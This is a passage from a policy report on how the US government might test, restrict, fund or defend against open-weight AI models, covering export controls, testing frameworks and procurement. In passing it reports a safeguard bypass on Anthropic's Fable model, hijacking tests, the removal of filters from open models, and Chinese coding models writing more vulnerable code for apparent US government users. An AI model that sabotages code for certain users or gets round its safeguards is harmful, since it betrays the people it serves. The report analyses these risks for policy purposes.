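| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

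Suppose tests show that a new closed model would let someone with a master's degree make a weapon from lightly regulated ingredients. The grid suggests restricting models or materials, and officials would need to act before an open-weight model matched the closed one. If a later model would let a hobbyist make the weapon, the grid would also suggest controls on fine-tuning.

Restrictions on models appear in 11 of the 16 squares, so NTIA's approach did not amount to a promise to leave developers alone. Restrictions are the only response where the law already controls the materials tightly but people with little training could still succeed, which is sensible because further controls on the materials would add little.

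The grid leaves out whether an equally capable foreign model is already free to download. If it is, restricting an American model achieves little, and tighter control of materials is the better choice. Elsewhere, NTIA raised the problem of foreign releases, but an official who used only the grid could miss it.

Filling in the grid would also be hard. For example, CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 did not check whether the answers were right, so it cannot show whether a hobbyist would succeed. Better estimates require uplift trials with people with different training.

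### Objections from both sides

NTIA acknowledged three serious weaknesses. Its findings provided little insight into future models. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released dangerous models. And the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them.

People who favour tighter control can argue that these admissions defeat the plan, because the weights may already be public by the time the evidence meets NTIA's high standard. The reply is that closed models give early warning. Anyone who had followed NTIA's advice would have expected an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 to match Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, and would have had about four months to prepare. But closed models can't show how many criminals will use an ability once it is freely available.

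NTIA also set no thresholds. It presented the grid as an illustration and left the numbers to specialists. That caution was reasonable, since any figure based on 2024 models would probably have become as outdated as the order's size limit. But NTIA gave no deadline for setting thresholds and addressed most of its recommendations to "the federal government" rather than to a particular office, so an official could agree with the whole plan without acting on it.

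Supporters of open weights can object that, under this plan, a company deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an open-weight model would not know whether the government would let it publish the weights. NTIA answered that restrictions would burden developers heavily and should require significant evidence, but that standard is too vague to plan around. Published thresholds would also help here, because developers would know the limit in advance and safety advocates could hold officials to it.

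The most outdated part of the plan is its choice of whom to restrict. NTIA's examples of developers that publish weights were Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral and two non-profit groups, but no Chinese company. Two years later, most of the best open-weight models were Chinese, and an American licensing rule could not reach them. Restrictions on release would therefore now affect only part of the supply, but the plan's measures to assess danger and strengthen defences are still useful against the Chinese models.

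### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day in office, in January 2025, as Mondaq notes. NTIA's report remained as nonbinding advice, but the revocation ended the order's requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government.

The AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to do much of the testing, became CAISI later that year. The new administration wanted to move away from the word "safety", according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. By October 2026 the body had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

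In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) cited a count of more than 10,000 public comments on the plan, about 30 times as many as NTIA had received. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that President Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, including one to promote exports of American AI technology.

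The Action Plan moved federal policy towards NTIA's third option. It left each developer to decide whether to publish weights but urged the government to support open models, partly because they could become global standards. It gave NTIA the job of helping smaller businesses adopt open models. It also kept some of the monitoring by directing CAISI to test advanced American models for national security risks and study models from rival countries. The plan did not revive NTIA's idea of thresholds that would trigger restrictions on open weights.

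CAISI got better at testing, but its institutional position weakened. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that by May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. The companies also gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards.

But in April the White House had asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put a new executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials had also made CAISI remove its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Staff continued to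 test models internally.

The halt either ended quickly or did not cover Chinese models, since CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after Zhipu released the model. The assessment showed why NTIA wanted the government to do its own tests. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test of software engineering. CAISI also found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, a far better result than for the DeepSeek models of 2025. An official who relied on the tests of the DeepSeek models would have overestimated the risk of hijacking GLM-5.2.

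CAISI has been slower to build tests with outside partners. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Scale AI, a data and evaluation company. Their first benchmark, DualChem, came out 20 months later, in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The roughly 30 models Scale tested were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. DualChem brings evaluators closer to the first indicator in NTIA's grid because it scores correct answers, but it does not test whether a novice could use those answers in a laboratory.

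### The August 2026 testing framework

President Trump signed the new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave security agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach that level. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners. Developers' participation is voluntary, and the order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

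The administration had finished the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and officials presented it to companies the next day. Press reports then seemed to disagree about which open-weight models were exempt. Ramkumar (2026), in The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that American models were exempt. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported that Chinese models were exempt.

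Both reports can be right. According to Ramkumar, who gives the fullest account of the framework's scope, it asks only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability to submit them, so it doesn't cover open-weight models from any country. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports an exemption for open models. These accounts rely on people familiar with the framework, because the White House has not published it. The published order doesn't mention open weights.

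The exemption matters more for American developers than for Chinese ones. Moonshot and Zhipu were unlikely to volunteer their models for American inspection, and CAISI can download the weights after release, as it did with GLM-5.2. NTIA had wanted some open-weight models tested before publication, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. The framework instead applies testing to models that a company can still change or switch off.

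Its defenders could fairly cite NTIA's own reasoning. American open-weight models trail the closed ones, so testing the closed ones already shows what open-weight models will be able to do. But an American company might one day publish the weights of a model stronger than any the government has tested. Xinhua reported that open-weight models that reached a breakthrough might later come under review, but that would protect the public only if officials learned of the breakthrough before the developer published the weights. The classified test also covers only hacking, so it would miss any biological risks a model posed.

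The review is voluntary, but companies have reasons to take part. Executives told Ramkumar's newspaper that skipping it would be risky if safety concerns emerged later, and OpenAI submitted its Astra model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the companies nor the government must publish the results or say who took part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework.

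A columnist in Semafor's *View* defended some of the secrecy, arguing that there is not yet a reliable way to certify a model as safe, and that the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Secrecy also keeps developers from training their models on the test. These are good reasons to hide the test questions, but they don't explain why the public can't know which kinds of model the framework covers.

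The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already hold security clearances and take no money from AI developers, check the assessments. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISSI, would publish the criteria for trusted partners. This would take extra time, but it would provide some of the outside scrutiny that NTIA recommended while keeping the tests secret.

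The table compares NTIA's main recommendations with the arrangements in late 2026.

| Task | Who does it now | How well |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and test models before release | NSA for hacking; CAISSI through agreements with companies | Regular tests of closed models, but voluntary and often secret; the August framework exempts open weights |
| Research the risks | CAISSI and a NIST consortium of about 280 members | Hard to judge, because the consortium had published no record of its work by May 2026 |
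| Keep a portfolio of risks and thresholds | NSA for hacking | One classified threshold; no public portfolio |
| Measure the runway | CAISSI, alongside Britain's AISI and Epoch AI | Well, though the estimates differ by several months |
| Develop benchmarks | CAISSI and partners such as Scale AI | Useful, but the first with Scale took 20 months |
| Keep expert staff | CAISSI and the security agencies | Real expertise, but unstable leadership at CAISSI in 2026 |
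| Restrict access when the danger justifies it | No agency has a standing process for open weights | No public trigger, and the June order creates no licensing power |
| Promote openness | White House, Commerce Department | Official policy since July 2025 |

The government has thus done best at measuring models and worst at deciding in advance what a measurement should lead to.

### Can a rule arrive within the runway?

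The runway is useful only if the government can act before it ends. Recent estimates put it at roughly four to eight months, and NTIA took nine months just to study the question and make recommendations.

Federal rulemaking is slow by design. An agency normally publishes a proposal, considers public comments and issues a final rule. For important rules the comment period is usually at least 60 days, and a major rule generally cannot take effect until 60 days after publication. Those two waits alone take about four months, and the agency also needs time to draft the rule, read the comments and get White House approval. If an agency had published a proposal on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before August. By then Zhipu was releasing GLM-5.3, which an American rule on developers would not have covered.

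Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, made a similar point more forcefully in August, saying that regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours of completing the process. That is fair criticism of rules that name a model or a size, but a rule based on what a model can do would last longer. The government can also move faster than ordinary rulemaking allows. It prepared the August framework in about two months, and it used export controls to block two Anthropic models in June.

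Early access helps only a little. If officials see a closed model 30 days before its release to trusted partners, they have five to nine months to prepare instead of four to eight. Writing the rule beforehand would save far more time, because the government would otherwise spend the months after a test deciding what to do. An agency could take comments on a threshold and a response before any model reached the threshold, so that the response could take effect as soon as a test showed that one had. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after the model came out. If the government could test a closed model as quickly, it would have at least three months left to restrict a comparable American release or warn hospitals and software companies.

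## What each policy tool can do, from release limits to subsidies

After a worrying test result, the government could restrict American releases of similar models or help hospitals prepare. Repairs to hospital networks would remain useful even after someone else published an equivalent model and made the restriction ineffective. Other policy tools target Chinese developers, the computing power they rent and American companies that use their models.

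### Licences and bans on publishing

Export controls may not stop a company from releasing an open-weight model, because they exempt most things that are already public. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of federal rules (eCFR), exempts unclassified software and technology that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. Posting something on the internet is one way to qualify. A company might therefore need a licence to send a file to one customer in Shanghai but not to post the same file online for anyone in the world to download.

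Commerce has narrowed the exemption so that it does not cover some published encryption software, or files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool could use directly to make a gun. The gun rule is the better precedent for model weights, because it covers files that can be used to do something dangerous, but not files that only explain how. Commerce could write a similar exception for the weights of models whose hacking or biological abilities exceed a set level. It could act quickly, because BIS can put a rule into force on the day of publication and take comments afterwards, as it did with a chip rule in November 2026.

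The Biden administration chose not to restrict open weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it did not restrict published weights, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) explains. The rule was mainly meant to prevent theft and diversion, and it set security conditions for foreign data centres that stored the models. In May 2025 BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The formal repeal came 18 months later.

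An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous, and that officials should choose how each model is released according to its risks. It is right that controls would be porous if they let a company publish a model for Americans but not for foreigners, because nobody could enforce that distinction. The argument is weaker against a rule that stops publication altogether, which would hold until someone stole the weights or matched the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but that developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

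A ban on releasing an American model's weights delays everyone who would have used them, including defenders, until a foreign equivalent appears. If the model is no better than Kimi K3, there is no delay, because an equivalent is already available. To justify a ban, a test would need to show that the model, once retrained for harmful use, is far more dangerous in a field where defenders need time to prepare than anything people can already download.

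Congress may give the federal government broader power over AI models. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

### Are model weights speech?

Anyone who wanted to publish a banned model could argue that the ban violates the First Amendment. The argument goes back to the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to post an encryption program called Snuffle. A panel of a federal appeals court held that Snuffle's source code was expressive enough to count as protected speech. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government settled before a new ruling. The opinion therefore has no legal force, but other courts have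 cited it widely, according to a Lawfare article. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

Weights are a harder case than source code because programmers write code partly to explain ideas to each other, but nobody reads a list of a trillion numbers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because people make them out of speech. If so, a law restricting them would have to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Another Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, calls the First Amendment case against SB 1047, a Californian safety bill,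 "quite weak", although its writers disagreed about the bill's merits.

No court ruling settles the question, so *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, prove that a film was unprotected and allow prompt review by a court. Applied to weights, those rules would give officials a few weeks to decide and make them identify the test result they relied on. That would also help developers, who now cannot know what would lead the government to object.

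### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government can act quickly against a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, inside or outside the United States. Kahn (2026) reported the order in Fortune, and a US official confirmed it to Bloomberg (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

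On 26 June Commerce let selected "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the order. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and report malicious activity to the government. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

The order's legal basis was shaky. BIS had said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet applied the order to all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued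 to overturn the order.

The evidence was also thin, if Anthropic described it correctly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had got round Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but Commerce has published no evidence to the contrary. An order like this should require proof that the bypass gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere.

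Commerce's letter took Anthropic's models off the market in one evening, and the department let them back 18 days later. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter would not have recalled any copies, and the "published" exemption would probably have put the files outside the regulations. The government therefore has the most legal power over closed models, where its mistakes are also easiest to correct.

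But the order also damaged trust in hosted American models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes in *Model Panic* that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and that Zhipu's founder publicly lamented the sudden restriction of leading models. R Street argues that foreign developers will avoid a technology that officials in Washington can switch off. This concern favors American open weights, because no order can withdraw a model that a customer already has.

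### Chips and rented computing

The United States cannot stop the Chinese company Moonshot from publishing a model, but it can make the next one harder to train. Export controls already stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, but the companies could apparently still rent time on those chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to China.

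BIS released a rule restricting remote access to advanced computing on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China, Macau or another restricted country access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to chips already installed and to linked data centres that share work. Suppliers must identify the data centre's customers. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

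The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Training commonly uses 16-bit numbers, so the limit allows 750,000 trillion operations a second (12 million ÷ 16). If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, it performs about 10²⁵ operations in a year. The largest training run for a released Chinese model used about 2 × 10²⁵, so a company just under the limit would need about two years to repeat it.

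Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. The same 750 chips are enough for 11 of the 64-chip systems that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3. The rule therefore restricts Chinese developers much more than Chinese users, and it does nothing about attackers who already have the weights.

Chinese companies can still train on chips made in China, smuggle American ones or shorten the work by distilling American models. The rule may also fail in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and that BIS had supported a bill to change this, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

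If the rule works, it will also make American release limits more useful, because attackers will wait longer for a foreign substitute. In Commey's illustrative figures, an adversary finds substitutes at a total rate of 0.95 a year, of which foreign releases supply 0.40. Halving the foreign share would lengthen the average wait from about 12.6 months to 16. Lag estimates for Chinese models trained after November 2026 will show whether anything like this happens. The rule would also slow the supply of cheap models to American companies, a burden that falls on firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash rather than on the government.

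### Sanctions for distillation

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government could sanction Chinese AI companies that had stolen intellectual property through distillation. By late November it had sanctioned none, according to a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times. Sanctions would punish past distillation and might deter more of it, but they could not remove the copied abilities from weights that Moonshot or DeepSeek has already published.

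Sanctions work mainly by cutting off money and trade. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, so a ban on payments alone would not stop them from using Qwen or Kimi. Their lawyers might still tell them to stop, since few companies want to risk violating a sanctions order. Sanctions would do more harm to developers that charge for hosted access or buy American services.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats the complaint as a trade dispute, quoting Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". This helps to separate the objection to unlawful copying from the objection to low prices. If Moonshot broke the law to copy Claude, it has harmed Anthropic whether or not it publishes the result, but if it merely sells too cheaply, American customers gain. The signatories of July's industry letter want the government to target unlawful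 extraction and leave ordinary distillation alone. To do so fairly, the government would need evidence that a court or an outside expert could examine, such as the account records that Anthropic says it has but hasn't published.

### Limits on using Chinese models

The government has the most freedom when it is the customer. It can refuse to buy software that contains Chinese models, as the chairmen of the two House committees have urged for federal systems. Such a ban would protect agencies from unsafe code, hijacked agents and dependence on a supply that China might cut off, but it would not delay attackers, because federal purchasing rules don't apply to them.

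The strongest evidence for a ban is a test that Booz Allen, a large government contractor, reported in June 2026. Three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Code from one, Qwen3-Coder, scored 130 per cent worse. Agencies should repeat the test on newer models, including American ones, because results can change quickly, as they did in CAISI's hijacking tests.

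A ban on Chinese models would be hard to enforce. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. A contractor may not know which model its supplier used. The Manhattan Institute says that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 were built on Chinese models, so officials would have to decide whether those count as Chinese.

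Requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models would be a milder step. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose this use on their websites, three people told Reuters in November. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Reuters described it as a way to "name and shame" companies without restricting them. Airbnb replied that it runs overwhelmingly on American models and uses a limited number of Chinese ones, all through approved American providers.

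Public shaming would discourage use whether or not it was dangerous. A label reading "we use Chinese AI" would apply equally to Airbnb's American-hosted copy of Qwen and to an app that sends private messages to a server in China. It would be more useful to require software suppliers to tell customers which model a product contains, which version it is and who runs it. If researchers later found a hidden trigger in that version, a water utility could check whether it was affected. Because this requirement would cost little and ban nothing, it needs much less evidence to justify it than a procurement ban does. But it depends on suppliers having this information, and on penalties for those that conceal it, as Anysphere at first concealed its use of Kimi.

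### Testing, head starts and tiers

The government could also allow publication on certain conditions. Its August 2026 testing framework exempts open weights, but the day after it was finished, officials told AI companies that they were considering extending it to open weights, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. An article in Tech Policy Press argues for this. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, just as closed developers should.

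A useful test of an open-weight model has to include changes an attacker could make after release, such as retraining the model or connecting it to a search tool. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before publishing it. Such testing delays the developer by a few weeks. It finds only the dangers that testers look for, so a government that tests for hacking alone will miss biological dangers.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, would make developers report more of these risks. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models would have to publish a safety plan, hire independent auditors every six months and disclose the risks they had assessed before each release. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports fines of up to $1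 million per violation per day. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain causes such as a cyberattack. The revenue limit exempts small companies, so a start-up could publish a very capable model without meeting these requirements.

Officials could also vary access according to the model's ability. *Beyond the Binary* proposes open release for most models and would let only approved researchers download the most dangerous ones. It compares this with UK Biobank, which gives vetted scientists access to medical data. But a single recipient can leak a model's weights. Meta gave the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. Other researchers could work with a model in a "sandbox", a closed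 environment where they can't see the weights. This is safer but gives them less freedom to retrain the model.

A defender-first release works only if it gives defenders a real head start, and R Street doubts that it does. After Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders, the security companies Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results by running older open-weight models on the same code. Aisle described its approach as "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere". R Street concludes that restricting access to a model doesn't prevent others from getting the same capability elsewhere.

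That conclusion goes too far, because the companies were searching code in which Mythos had already found flaws, which is easier than starting without a hint. On harder tasks, such as building browser exploits, GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview, and no open-weight model was known to have completed AISI's 32-step network attack until Kimi K3 did in July. Restricted access seems to have given defenders a few months' advantage in the hardest tasks, and perhaps none in searching familiar code. Giving defenders a head start is justified when tests show that no combination of downloadable models can do what the new model does.

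### Where Amodei and his critics disagree

Dario Amodei responded to the industry letter by proposing compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, rather than a ban on open ones. His company, Anthropic, has also accepted that such rules could apply to it. Even while objecting to the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

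The Cato Institute thinks that government favouring one kind of model is a greater risk than open weights. It argues that open models give people more choice and make it harder for the state to control access to information. In its one security example, the Hugging Face break-in, it wrongly blames Claude for an attack that OpenAI's models carried out, but it is right that the defenders benefited from an open model. R Street accepts that open models carry risks, such as tampering, and prefers voluntary federal guidelines and investment in ways to check models.

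None of them supports a ban, so they disagree mainly over compulsory tests. The same test would affect open and closed models differently. Suppose an open-weight model and a closed one can both write working exploits. The closed model may pass because its filters block attackers, while the open one fails because attackers can remove its filters. Supporters of open weights could fairly call that a ban in effect. Amodei could reply that the rule reflects a real difference in danger.

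The signatories of the industry letter want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a hosted service, which the developer can correct after the first serious incident, but by then it is too late to withdraw published weights. Amodei's argument is therefore stronger for models well ahead of anything people can download. Cato and R Street are more persuasive about models that only match what is already available, since a long test would delay American companies while attackers used Kimi K3. A law could reflect both arguments by requiring the strictest tests only when early results show a large increase in danger over existing open models, measured from a fixed date so that small increases don't add up unnoticed.

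### Paying for American open models

Congress could also try to replace Chinese models instead of restricting them. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act was introduced on 27 August 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152*, 2026) and passed a House subcommittee five days later. It tells the Commerce Department to find out what prevents people from adopting American open models and to work with companies to remove those obstacles. Commerce would also assess models from rival countries for risks such as censorship, weak safeguards and help with weapons, and publish a comparison with American models. The sponsor's press release, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), mentions no subsidy, so the bill would not pay for a model, but it would produce better information than the House investigation of three companies did.

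Leading AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes granting it to those that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. It argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around. Licences also matter, and among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 per cent of Chinese models use one of two permissive licences, compared with 29 per cent of American ones.

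The institute admits that few models would be good enough to attract users, safe enough to publish and not too useful to competitors. If a company published each model eight months after its commercial launch, a Chinese equivalent would usually be available already, so the release would add little danger. But it would attract mainly users who wanted an American supplier. Publishing after two months would attract more users but give attackers a real improvement over the models they already had. Congress would also have to decide what happens when a model fails its evaluation. Otherwise, a company could keep its antitrust protection while submitting only models that were bound to fail.

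Direct public funding would avoid that problem, since the government could make publication a condition of the money. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, for open models aimed at scientists. But training one leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and newer models surpass it within months, so a government that wanted to compete with Kimi K3 would have to pay again every year. Funding computing power, shared datasets and testing tools, as the industry letter requests, would cost less and help several developers at once, but it would not guarantee that any of them published a strong model.

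Funding American open models does not delay attackers, and the models also help China. This funding is easiest to justify for abilities that attackers can already download, such as ordinary coding and customer service, where it gives American buyers a supplier they trust.

### Strengthening the likely targets

Funding defence helps against attackers using any model, whether they downloaded it, stole it or tricked a provider into giving them access. The House draft includes some support for defence, with sections on helping people who maintain critical open-source software and on securing model weights (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Congress's auditors would review weight protection and open-source security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The draft would also renew the law that lets companies share information about threats without risking lawsuits. Congress had extended that law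 only until the end of September.

The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Testing can reveal threats, but somebody still has to install the patches. In Commey's baseline, faster deployment helps defenders more than a longer head start, so paying small hospitals and utilities for technicians, replacement equipment and planned downtime may achieve more than extending a ban.

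Some targets cannot prepare in time. A factory may not be able to replace its control system for years, and a society cannot vaccinate people against an unknown virus. Defense against biological weapons instead relies on checking orders for synthetic DNA, controlling dangerous materials and detecting outbreaks early. The threat of these weapons may also justify restricting models, because vaccines take much longer to deliver than software updates.

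Defensive spending is the policy tool that needs the least evidence to justify, since most of these measures would be worthwhile against ordinary hackers and natural diseases. Money is limited, so the government should spend first on systems whose failure would kill people.

### How the tools compare

The table assumes that a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model within six months, near the middle of recent lag estimates.

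| Tool | Does it still help? | Can the government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or licence for publishing weights | Little, except for the months gained | Yes, but developers may have given up on open models |
| Order against a hosted model | Little | Yes; the June order lasted 18 days |
| Chip and remote-access controls | Yes, by slowing the next foreign model | Yes, but China keeps the chip industry it has built |
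| Sanctions for distillation | Not against the published model; they may deter further copying | Yes, though China may have retaliated |
| Federal procurement ban | Yes, because it concerns the foreign model itself | Yes, at the cost of changing software again |
| Disclosure by companies or suppliers | Yes | Yes |
| Testing before publication | Yes as a warning, but little as a reason for further delay | Yes, until the developer publishes |
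| Defender-first release | Only where defenders finish repairs in time | Yes, until the developer publishes |
| Downloads for approved researchers | Little | Only if nobody leaks the weights |
| Funding or safe harbour for American open models | Yes, by offering a trusted alternative | It can stop the support but not recall the models |
| Strengthening likely targets | Yes | It can stop spending, and completed repairs remain useful |
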